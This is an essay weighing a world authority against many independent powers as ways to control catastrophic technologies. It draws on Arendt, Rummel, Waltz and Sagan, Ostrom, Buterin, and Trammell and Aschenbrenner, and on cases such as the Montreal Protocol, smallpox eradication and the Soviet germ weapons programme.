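Hannah Arendt objected to a world sovereign even if it governed well. She fled Germany in 1933 and was stateless until she became a US citizen in 1951. In a 1957 essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers, she described a single power with a monopoly of violence over the whole earth as "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny". She also thought it would end political life as people know it, because politics requires many different people and powers that limit one another. In her view, a citizen is always a citizen of one country among others.

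Democracy did not fully reassure Hannah Arendt. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she warned that a highly organised humanity might one day decide by majority vote that it would be better off without some of its members. Those people would have no one else to appeal to.

Other countries give people somewhere to flee, a standard to compare their own government with, and sometimes rescue. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany for the West before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people could not "vote with their feet" in this way under a world government. Rescue is rarer, but Vietnam's army overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979, and Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin from Uganda the same year.

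A federation preserves some of this freedom, because people can move between its members. But the central government can stop members from sheltering those who arrive. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in the free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Thousands of them then went on to Canada, where American law did not apply.

The outside world often fails people, too. At a conference in Évian in 1938, delegates from 32 countries discussed Jewish refugees from Nazi rule, and hardly any offered to take many more. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. Arendt argued that the system of states had produced stateless people like her, who had lost their rights along with their citizenship. A decent world government could end statelessness, because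 it would have nowhere to expel anyone to. Losing the outside world is therefore dangerous mainly if the world government becomes cruel.

### How many people have states killed?

Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. The Chinese figure includes 30 million who starved in the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the country and collectivise its farms.

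The American political scientist R. J. Rummel produced the best-known estimate of how many people governments have killed. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, several times the number who died in battle. He later raised his figure for the whole century to about 262 million. Much of the increase came from raising his estimate for colonial rule and adding the Great Leap famine, which he had left out because he did not think Mao had intended it.

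Rummel's totals are probably much too high. He collected published estimates, many of them unreliable, and chose a figure within their range, so exaggerated sources could raise the result. In 2004, Tomislav Dulić examined Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia and found them inflated. The difference between Rummel's figures and later estimates is largest for the Soviet Union, to which he attributed about 62 million deaths. Archives that opened around 1991 record about 800,000 executions under Stalin and more than 1.5 million deaths in the labour camps. Later estimates that include famine and deportation mostly range from 6 to 20 million deaths, depending on which famine deaths historians count as killing.

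But even a third of Rummel's original total would be more than 50 million people killed by governments. Nobody outside government has come close to killing that many, so anyone who proposes a world authority has to explain why it would be different.

A world regime that behaved like the worst national ones could cause a catastrophe of the size Bostrom wants to prevent. The Great Leap famine killed about 4.6 per cent of China's population, equivalent to roughly 380 million people in today's world. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a quarter of Cambodians in less than four years. The same share of humanity would be about 2 billion people, well above Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. But these are the worst cases, and most governments have never done anything similar. Rummel concluded that democracies rarely murder their own citizens in large numbers.

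The record also supports world government in one respect, because much mass killing has happened during wars between states. Of the roughly 6 million Jews whom the Nazis and their collaborators murdered, fewer than 200,000 were German Jews. The Nazis could reach most of the others because Germany had conquered or dominated their countries. The Ottoman government killed hundreds of thousands of Armenians during the First World War. A world authority that had prevented these wars might have prevented much of the killing too. It would have done less to prevent Stalin's famine or Mao's, which both happened in peacetime under governments that already controlled their whole territory.

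### Would people fight over the centre?

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the prospect of a world government would lead states to prepare for world civil war. A central government would need great power to hold together countries with little loyalty to one another. The more power it had, the more each country would gain by controlling it and lose if a rival did. Waltz pointed out that the most destructive wars in the century after Napoleon's defeat took place within states. One of these, the Taiping Rebellion in China, may have killed 20 million people.

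Yugoslavia shows how such a war can start. By 1989 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević and his allies controlled four of the eight votes in the federal presidency. Leaders in Slovenia and Croatia feared domination by Serbia and declared independence in 1991. The federal army, whose officers were mostly Serbs, fought first to keep the country together and then for Serbian territory. The wars killed well over 100,000 people.

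Founding the government could also start a war. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Jacques Rousseau considered a plan for a European federation and decided that only a revolution could bring it about. He thought the federation might do more harm in a moment than it would prevent for ages, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Federations can survive such conflicts. Switzerland's civil war of 1847 lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people, and the Swiss adopted a federal constitution the next year. But the cantons had been allies for centuries, which gave them the kind of community that Niebuhr thought the world lacked.

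The danger of civil war is hard to reduce without increasing the danger of tyranny. If member states keep their armies, they can resist a world dictator, but they can also fight the government or one another. If they disarm, as Clark and Sohn proposed, civil war becomes less likely, but nobody can resist whoever takes control of the central force. Spreading the force over many countries and recruiting it from all of them would make it harder to seize, though it might also split in a crisis.

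### Who would correct its mistakes?

Even a well-meaning government may not learn that something is going wrong if people are afraid to tell it. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. Based on these reports, the government took grain from the villages and exported millions of tonnes in 1959. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy that summer, Mao dismissed him. In 1961 China began buying large amounts of wheat from Canada and Australia. A world government that had imposed Mao's policies everywhere would have had nobody to buy from.

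Caplan thinks totalitarian governments are less likely to foresee disasters but are sometimes good at dealing with those they take seriously. Stalin ignored warnings that Germany was about to invade, but his scientists built an atomic bomb very quickly once he gave it priority. A central authority might therefore deal effectively with the danger it was founded to prevent but fail to foresee others.

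A *single point of failure* is a part whose failure brings down the whole system, with nothing outside it to correct the error. Bostrom concedes that global governance could create one. In 1948 the Soviet government effectively banned genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Biologists elsewhere kept working and found the structure of DNA five years later, so Soviet scientists had a developed science to rejoin when the ban ended in the 1960s. A worldwide ban might have lasted longer, because there would have been no foreign discoveries to embarrass the officials who imposed it.

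In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel makes a similar argument about whole civilisations. He argues that Europe benefited because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire, whereas dynasties repeatedly reunited China. A European with an unwelcome idea could take it to a rival ruler. Portugal's king refused to pay for Columbus's voyage, but the rulers of Spain agreed. When the Ming court ended China's great naval expeditions in the 1430s, no other Chinese ruler could continue them.

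Scheidel considers this competition between European states essential to modern economic growth. Other historians give more weight to coal or colonies, and India was often divided too but did not industrialise first, so fragmentation was at most one of several causes. European states also fought one another for centuries and kept improving their guns and warships. The competition that Scheidel credits with prosperity therefore also increased destructive power, which makes his history weaker evidence against centralisation.

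The economist Robin Hanson replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper in 2018 with *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias. He argued that researchers who look for new benefits of governance in future scenarios should look just as hard for new drawbacks.

Hanson also questioned whether small groups are becoming able to do more harm, because nobody had shown him a data series with that trend. He quoted Anders Sandberg's calculation that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle score about the same per dollar on Dupuy's lethality index. Hanson is right that the trend needs evidence, although past prices cannot rule out a sudden change in biology.

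Caplan also worried about designing institutions around extreme scenarios, since lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law", and he thought governments had responded badly to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder made one such prediction in the chapter before his in Bostrom and Cirkovic. They wrote that tiny factories able to build almost anything, including copies of themselves, might exist before 2020 if a large programme started around 2010. They argued that, without adequate defences, as few actors as possible should try to acquire the resulting weapons.

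Nobody started a programme on that scale, and no such factory exists. If governments had set up a world authority in 2008 to control the technology, it would still be guarding against a weapon that nobody can make. Experts also underestimate technologies. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atomic transformations as "moonshine", twelve years before Hiroshima. An authority that waited for firm evidence might act too late. It would therefore have to start some programmes on weaker evidence, and it would need a way to close those that turned out to be unnecessary.

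### Who would declare the emergency?

The people who decide how serious a threat is may also gain power from it. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call the habit of using emergency powers to reassert authority the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. During the Cold War, the danger of a sudden attack helped justify giving the American president sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Cremer and Kemp expect that fear of human extinction could justify even stronger measures.

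Critics also object that surveillance would often leave the most dangerous people in charge. Powerful states, their arms industries and large technology companies create many of the worst risks and control most of the means of surveillance. A system that watched everyone else would do little about the weapons these organisations were building.

Emergency powers may not even work well. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments relied more on emergency provisions, even after the researchers accounted for the severity of the disaster. This is weak evidence that the powers caused the deaths, because badly run governments may both use such powers more and respond poorly to disasters.

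Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's conditional argument when they describe universal surveillance as his preferred solution. But they worry mainly about what politicians could do with the idea, and an aspiring dictator would have no reason to repeat Bostrom's qualifications.

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would have bad incentives even if its leaders sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophe. He reasons that it could do this only while it stayed in power, so it would treat dissent as a threat to humanity's safety. It would gain by exaggerating danger and finding enemies to blame, because frightened people accept more control. Its leaders might suppress harmless inventions that could enrich their opponents, while secretly developing dangerous ones to stay ahead of everyone else.

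Tabarrok also points out that having the power to solve a problem does not make a government want to solve it. Many governments could tax pollution but subsidise fossil fuels instead, because the people who benefit are better organised than those who pay. The leaders of a world government would face similar lobbying. Bostrom acknowledges the dangers of surveillance and global governance, as one reader of the essay replied, but he does not explain how to keep such a government loyal to its purpose.

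Secrecy would make it hard to tell whether a central authority was exaggerating its successes. It could claim to have stopped someone from making a terrible weapon, then refuse to publish the details because they might help the next attacker. The United States had a milder version of this problem. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, intelligence officials said that its surveillance programmes had helped to stop more than fifty plots. An official oversight board examined the phone programme and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. This correction began with Snowden, who had left the country before newspapers published his story, and it depended on a free press and a legislature that could change the law.

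Cremer and Kemp's remedy is democratic control, including assemblies of ordinary citizens who would examine proposals to reduce catastrophic risks. They expect citizens to reject extreme measures that would endanger them. But weeks after the September 11 attacks, the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and many of its powers were popular. Democracy may be better at ending an abuse than at preventing one. In 1975 Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency, censored the press and detained more than 100,000 people without trial. Voters removed her in 1977, but only after she chose to hold an election.

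### Can narrow powers or shared control remove the danger?

Defenders of central control can avoid many of these dangers by proposing an authority with a narrow task. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has no army, cannot tax anyone and governs no territory, so it could hardly become a tyranny that people would need to flee. The objections about tyranny and having nowhere to flee therefore apply mainly to a world government, or to an agency with its own weapons or police.

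A narrow agency can also face a struggle for control, though it is unlikely to become a war. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the agency that inspects the destruction of chemical weapons. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The Americans accused him of mismanagement, while he said they wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. An international tribunal later ruled that his dismissal was unlawful.

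The objection about uncorrected mistakes applies almost fully to an agency within its own field. If one body licensed all research on a dangerous germ and wrongly blocked work on a vaccine, no laboratory could legally prove it wrong. The objection about emergencies also applies, because officials can use fear to extend a narrow mandate. Caplan imagines a global environmental agency that gradually becomes a government, because controlling pollution affects most of the economy. The IAEA has not become a government in nearly seventy years, perhaps because its member states control its budget and can leave.

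A federal constitution could limit a broader authority in a similar way. It could let member states keep their own courts, police and taxes, and allow the central government to act only on a short list of dangers. These limits would hold only if the members could enforce them, because a court can declare an order illegal but can't by itself stop the central police from carrying it out.

Limiting the agency to one task would be a much weaker safeguard if anyone could make the weapon at home. Preventing attacks would then require something close to universal surveillance, and the objections to a world government would apply again, even if the agency officially had only that one task.

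Requiring several bodies to approve each use of a surveillance system could make abuse less likely. Suppose that five independent bodies each have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper search and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a necessary one. If all five must agree, an improper search has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of approval, but a necessary one has about a 23 per cent chance of being blocked. If any three are enough, both errors are much less likely than with a single body, with about a 0.9 per cent chance of approving an improper search and a 0.1 per cent chance of blocking a necessary one.

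Most of the protection against abuse disappears if one group can control all five bodies. A 5 per cent chance of such a takeover would raise the chance of approving an improper search from 0.9 to nearly 6 per cent. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether secret reviewers are independent. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that reviews intelligence surveillance refused only 11 of about 34,000 requests. The judges may have been too trusting, or officials may have withdrawn or corrected weak requests before the court could refuse them. The public could not tell which, because the files were secret.

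## How could many independent powers keep dangerous technology in check?

The dangers of a central authority are a reason to prefer many independent powers only if those powers can control dangerous technology themselves. They might do this by threatening retaliation, limiting one another through agreements, making rules at many levels at once, or building defences.

### Deterrence

Kenneth Waltz, who expected the prospect of a world government to provoke civil war, also thought the world would become safer if nuclear weapons slowly spread to more states. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981), he argued that governments are careless about war when they expect to lose little. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War because they expected an easy victory, but no government can expect one against a country that might destroy its cities.

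Deterrence can work even if the chance of retaliation is small. Suppose an attacker would gain G from a conquest and lose L if the victim struck back, and the chance of retaliation is r. The attacker can expect a net gain only if G is greater than rL. If L is a thousand times G, a 0.1 per cent chance of retaliation cancels the gain, so a poor country with a few well-hidden bombs can deter a rich one.

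Waltz assumed that rulers want to stay in power, not that they are decent. "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule," he wrote. Idi Amin and Muammar Gaddafi had a reputation for recklessness, but he observed that both became cautious when foreign action might have removed them from power. He also doubted that any state would attack anonymously, because it could not be sure of staying hidden. He wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly so that each new owner had time to learn how much the weapons limit what it can do.

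He accepted that a minor nuclear state might one day use its weapons, but replied that this would not end the world. His case therefore depends on comparing the wars that nuclear weapons prevent with the wars they make worse. Suppose two rivals have an even chance of fighting a conventional war that would kill a million people, and nuclear weapons would prevent it. The weapons would then save 500,000 lives on average. But if a nuclear war between the rivals would kill 50 million, a 1 per cent chance of one cancels that benefit.

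Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, replied that the military organisations that handle the weapons do not behave like a single rational ruler. His chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book he wrote with Waltz, sets out what stable deterrence requires. A state that gets the bomb first must not attack a rival that is still building one. Both must have weapons that would survive a surprise attack, and nobody may set one off by accident or without authority. Waltz expected governments to meet these requirements out of self-interest, but Sagan expected officers to follow routines and protect their own service, even when that harms the country.

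He also thought officers were more likely than civilians to favour preventive war, partly because they learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces and to leave the aftermath to politicians. But civilians have favoured it too. In 1950 Francis Matthews, the civilian secretary of the US navy, suggested that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

The argument about accidents has better support. In 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed the warheads were missing. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate.

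India and Pakistan are also the closest thing to a test of this dispute. In a passage reprinted in South Asian Voices' *Quote of the week realism and nuclear South Asia*, Scott Sagan concludes that nuclear weapons have not produced stable deterrence there. The two countries fought in 1999, and again for four days in May 2025 with aircraft, missiles and drones. Waltz's supporters can answer that both conflicts stayed small, but Pakistani generals planned the 1999 operation with little civilian scrutiny, which fits Sagan's theory better than Waltz's.

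More nuclear states also mean more relationships that can go wrong. Nine states form 36 pairs, while eighteen, the highest number Waltz mentioned, would form 153. Most pairs have no serious quarrel, but deterrence has to work every time in those that do. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Scott Sagan has to be right only once. Waltz thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several, because each can judge the other's strength more easily. He expected that arrangement to last, but the Soviet Union collapsed ten years later, and China's arsenal is now growing quickly.

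### Mutual restraint

Deterrence leaves the weapons in place. The American political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that states can do better by binding one another. In his account, people face violence under anarchy and domination under unlimited government. As weapons reach further and do more damage, groups that could once ignore each other need some form of common government, and nuclear weapons have extended this need to the whole world. Deudney therefore accepts much of the race thesis, but he rejects a world state because it would replace the danger of anarchy with the danger of domination.

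He proposes an order whose members restrain one another and have no ruler above them. His main historical model is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War, when the states had their own militias and the federal government had a small army and divided powers. That system ended in a civil war, and until then its limits on federal power helped to protect slavery. For nuclear weapons, he recommends arms control that leaves fewer of them and makes them slower to use, backed by shared institutions.

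Argentina and Brazil are a more encouraging example. In 1981 Waltz likened Argentina's relationship with Brazil to Pakistan's with India. Both South American countries then had military governments and partly secret nuclear programmes. After civilians returned to power, the two presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 the countries created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's plants. Neither country built a bomb. Their task was easier than India and Pakistan's because they had no territory like Kashmir to fight over.

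Mutual restraint depends on detecting cheating soon enough. Suppose restraint is worth 1 unit a year to each of two states, secret cheating is worth 3 a year to the cheat, and the open arms race that follows discovery is worth nothing. Over 20 years, each state gains 20 if both show restraint. A cheat gains 6 if its rival finds out after two years and 30 if it stays hidden for ten. On these figures, a state gains more by cheating if it can keep the cheating secret for about seven years. If a head start would let the cheat win a war outright, punishment might never come.

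States can also leave an agreement or let it lapse, as the United States and Russia did with New START. Deudney wants shared institutions to make leaving harder. But the harder it becomes to leave, the more those institutions resemble the authority above states that he wants to avoid.

### Overlapping authorities

*Polycentric governance* means rule-making by many overlapping authorities at different levels, none of which is supreme. Its best-known advocate was Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In her 2010 article "Polycentric Systems for Coping with Collective Action and Global Environmental Change", she argued that cities, companies, regions and states should act on climate change without waiting for one global agreement.

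She had studied smaller problems for decades. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police forces and found that small and medium-sized departments generally served residents better than large ones, although crime laboratories benefited from a larger scale. She also studied villages that had managed fisheries, forests or irrigation canals for generations, even though standard theory predicted that people would ruin a shared resource unless a government or a private owner took it over.

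Her explanation was that people who deal with each other repeatedly learn whom to trust. Different communities also try different rules, so each can copy what works elsewhere, and one bad rule does not affect everybody. This depends on people having reliable information about the benefits and drawbacks of what they do, caring about the resource, and expecting to need it for a long time. They must also be able to talk to one another, value a good reputation, and notice and punish those who break the rules. It helps if they have solved problems together before.

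Companies that make DNA to order show how far this approach can go with a dangerous technology. In 2009 several of them formed a consortium whose members screen customers and check orders for sequences from dangerous germs. No treaty required them to, and governments later built on their work. The consortium says its members account for about 80 per cent of the market, but someone with bad intentions can order from the rest. Ostrom acknowledged this problem, which she called leakage, along with free riding and inconsistent rules.

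A greater difficulty is that communities learn partly by making mistakes. A village that sets its fishing quota too high can lower it after a bad season, but a country whose laboratory rules are too lax may find out only after it has started a pandemic, when it is too late for other countries as well. Polycentric governance therefore suits technologies whose failures are small or give early warning.

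### Defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed *defensive acceleration* in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", and developed the idea in another essay in January 2025. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, especially those that work without a central controller. His reason is partly political, since people who can protect themselves have less need to submit to a protector. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent.

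Buterin recommends defending against germs with indoor air filters, better tests and early warning, and vaccines that people can develop quickly. Together, these measures can stop an outbreak even if none works perfectly. Suppose each person infected with a new germ would infect three others. If cleaner air halves transmission and early testing cuts the rest by two-fifths, each infected person passes the germ to only 0.9 others (3 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the outbreak shrinks. Filters also reduce ordinary colds and influenza, so a school or company has a reason to install them even if nobody attacks. But they don't stop germs that spread through water or touch.

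For computers, Buterin favours secure hardware and software that programmers can prove correct. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved mathematically that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification. The project took roughly 20 person-years, though the code was only about 8,700 lines long. Once this work is done, everyone can copy the result for almost nothing, whereas every new building needs its own filters.

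Defence is least promising against nuclear weapons, because an attacker can add cheap decoys and more warheads. Bostrom suggests that no technology may be able to protect against them, in which case the world stays vulnerable as long as people know how to build them. Defences can also help attackers. A government with an excellent missile shield might feel safe enough to strike first, and research on a vaccine may reveal how to make a germ that evades it.

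### Does rapid progress find protection in time?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that open and rapid progress is a defence. He keeps Bostrom's urn but assumes that every black ball has an antidote somewhere in it. If the urn contains only one black ball and its antidote, people who draw one at a time have an even chance of drawing the black one first, but they are safe if they draw both together. He concludes that more researchers should draw at the same time.

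The benefit is much smaller when the urn holds more balls. With 100 balls, one of them black and one its antidote, drawing ten at a time lowers the chance of drawing the black ball before its antidote only from 50 to about 45 per cent. If there were ten black balls, each with its own antidote and each fatal if drawn before it, people drawing one ball at a time would have about one chance in a thousand of surviving (0.5¹⁰). Drawing ten at a time would raise this to only about two in a thousand.

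Tabarrok has a better argument for cases where people can survive for a while without the antidote. Suppose a new weapon creates a 2 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe until somebody invents a defence 20 years later. The total risk is about 33 per cent. If all research went twice as fast, the defence would arrive after ten years and the total risk would be about 18 per cent. This assumes that faster research does not also make the weapon cheaper or put it into more hands.

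His most doubtful assumption is that an antidote always exists. He infers this because harmless inventions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, but a million useful inventions might include nothing that stops a nuclear explosion. An antidote also has to reach people. Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but mass vaccination began only that December, and many poorer countries waited much longer.

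He is more persuasive about the harm careless restrictions can do. A regulator who cannot tell dangerous technologies from technologies that protect against them will hold back both. If governments banned using lasers to enrich uranium, law-abiding power companies would comply first, and the research might continue mainly in countries that wanted bombs.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful model. It first assumes that yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If civilisation must pass through 50 years at a risk of 1 per cent a year before it reaches safety, it has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through. At double the speed, it takes 25 years and the chance is about 78 per cent. Staying at any level that carries a constant risk eventually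 ends in catastrophe, but so does progress at any speed if no safe level lies ahead.

To explain why safety might lie ahead, they add a policy-maker who can give up consumption to reduce risk. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of possible consumption that people keep, so that consumption is C = Ax. The yearly risk is

δ = kAᵅxᵝ = kAᵅ⁻ᵝCᵝ

where k is a constant. Better technology raises the risk if x stays the same. But if β is greater than α, a society that holds its consumption steady and spends all further gains on safety will see the risk fall. People must also care less and less about extra consumption as they grow richer, and fast enough. In the main example, an extra dollar is worth about 65 per cent less to somebody who consumes twice as much.

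Under these assumptions, the risk first rises and then falls, because societies choose to spend a larger share of their resources on safety as they grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a risk that is now 0.1 per cent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. In that case, civilisation's chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

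The condition that β exceeds α means that a society can always buy enough protection with the gains from new technology, which is close to what the centralisers dispute. If protection keeps getting harder to afford, the only safe future in the model is one in which consumption falls towards zero. Aschenbrenner, in an early version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that other formulas could replace the one he used for risk.

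The model also does not describe many independent powers, since it assumes one planner who sets good safety policy for everybody. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that states may build dangerous weapons out of fear of their rivals, however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result. In one of their examples, which puts the race thesis in mathematical form, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule that faster research does not affect. Civilisation may survive if technology grows slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes certain if it grows faster than the safety measures can offset.

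Speed has a different effect if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them. A hundred experiments that each carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe carry a combined risk of about 63 per cent, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping after ten would limit the risk to about 10 per cent. Bostrom's urn works like this, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that in such cases acceleration may help, harm or make no difference. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high, though growth beyond that rate would add to the danger.

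The choice also depends on how far ahead people look. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might be better if the coming peak of risk is very high. On the illustrative figures above, if a society froze its technology at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, its chance of survival would stay above 65 per cent for about 430 years. After that, the society that had kept developing its technology would be more likely to have survived.

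### Four attempts at shared control

The Montreal Protocol combined several of these mechanisms. Its members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join became expensive. Richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to other chemicals. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could profit from selling substitutes. Every member of the UN eventually joined, and CFC production has almost ended.

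The protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. They didn't need the right to search Chinese factories, because the gas had drifted abroad. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

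Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, directed the intensified effort that began in 1967. Health workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them, and the last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. The World Health Organization coordinated the work but could not compel any government to take part. Health workers in parts of South Asia did, however, vaccinate some people by force.

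Smallpox was an unusually good target. It had no animal hosts, its rash was easy to recognise, and the vaccine was cheap and survived in hot climates. Governments also wanted the same outcome, since a country gains nothing when its neighbours have the disease. Dangerous inventions more often give their owners some advantage.

Each country gets the full benefit of the fuel it burns, while the whole world shares the damage from the greenhouse gases. A country with 2 per cent of the world's population might pay the whole cost of cutting its emissions and receive about 2 per cent of the benefit. Governments have been negotiating over emissions since the early 1990s, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about two-thirds higher in 2024 than in 1990.

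Ostrom thought the standard analysis was too gloomy, because cutting emissions also brings local benefits such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere helped cut the price of solar panels by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, and other countries could then buy them without any international agreement. Forecasts of warming this century have fallen from nearly 4 degrees in 2015 to less than 3. That progress would have been far too slow for the more sensitive climate that Bostrom imagined.

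The worst failure involved germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans developing or possessing them but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined, and at about the same time it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. According to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, the Soviet Union kept tonnes of smallpox virus for weapons, despite having done so much to eradicate the disease.

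In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

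Centralisers can read this as proof that treaties without enforcement fail. The Soviet Union hid its programme for about fifteen years, long enough to make cheating worthwhile in the earlier illustration. Inspectors might have found it sooner, but germs are much harder to monitor than uranium, because the same fermenters can make vaccines and weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, but they still needed four years to make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons.

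Pluralists can reply that the most dangerous holder of germ weapons was a powerful state, with far more skill and money than Aum Shinrikyo. A world authority would have at least as much of both. If Biopreparat had belonged to such an authority, Pasechnik would have had no other country to flee to, and no rival government would have pressed for the truth.

The two readings are compatible. The first supports inspections, which governments could set up without merging. They negotiated over an inspection system for the convention until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has none. The second supports inspecting the inspecting power too. Neither shows that a higher authority could have forced Soviet leaders to comply, since the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal and a Security Council veto.

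### People who are willing to die

The strongest argument for central control is that deterrence does not work on the apocalyptic residual. In the earlier formula, L is close to zero for somebody who wants to die, so no threat of retaliation outweighs the gain. If defence also costs more than attack, independent powers seem to have no way left to stop such a person.

Threats may still work on the people such an attacker needs, such as suppliers, teachers and governments that provide shelter, because they usually want to live. But this protection is unreliable. The Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden after the September 2001 attacks, although they could expect an American invasion, and they lost power within weeks.

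Defence works whatever the attacker wants. It can also cost far more than the attack when the defenders are much richer. If a small group could prepare a germ for 10 million dollars and the world had to spend 100 billion dollars a year to contain it, defence would cost ten thousand times as much as the attack but still take less than 0.1 per cent of world output. Between two equally rich states, having to spend even three times as much as the attacker could ruin the defender.

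Some defences also keep working against many attackers. The earlier calculation showed that an authority facing 8,000 attempts must intercept almost every one. Suppose instead that cleaner air and testing ensure that each infected person infects no more than 0.9 others on average. An outbreak that begins with 100 people ends after about 1,000 cases. If all 8,000 attackers succeeded, about 8 million people would fall ill. That would be a terrible disaster, but well short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. To achieve this, the defences would have to be in place nearly everywhere and work against whatever germs the attackers chose.

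None of this helps against "easy nukes", because filters and vaccines can't stop an explosion. Spreading people out would reduce the deaths from each bomb, but it would mean abandoning cities. Pluralists have no good answer. They can reply only that nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible, and that a central authority would need almost perfect surveillance to stop it.

### Which technologies suit pluralism?

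Whether independent powers can manage a technology depends mostly on what it costs, how easily others can detect it, whether defenses can keep up with attacks, and how many actors must cooperate.

| Technology | Cost to acquire | Detection | Protection | Actors | Record without a central authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Moderate | Easy, from air samples | Affordable substitutes | Few producers | Production almost ended |
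| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Fairly easy | Very poor | Nine states | No use in war since 1945, but large arsenals |
| Greenhouse gases | Low | Easy | Substitutes getting cheaper | Billions of users | Emissions still high |
| State germ weapons | Moderate | Hard | Depends on the germ | Few states | Large secret programme |
| "Easy nukes" | Almost nothing | Almost impossible | Almost none | Anyone | Hypothetical |

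When a technology is expensive, few actors can acquire it, and most of them are governments with something to lose, which deterrence requires. Mutual restraint depends most on easy detection. Members of the Montreal Protocol were able to catch a violation from abroad, while the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme despite a treaty that nearly everyone supported.

Good protection can make up for weakness in the other properties. Many people can make computer viruses, and investigators often cannot tell who made a particular one, but independent companies keep most computers working by fixing flaws and backing up data. Having many actors is therefore tolerable when each can do only limited harm, but dangerous when one failure affects everybody and nobody can repair the damage.

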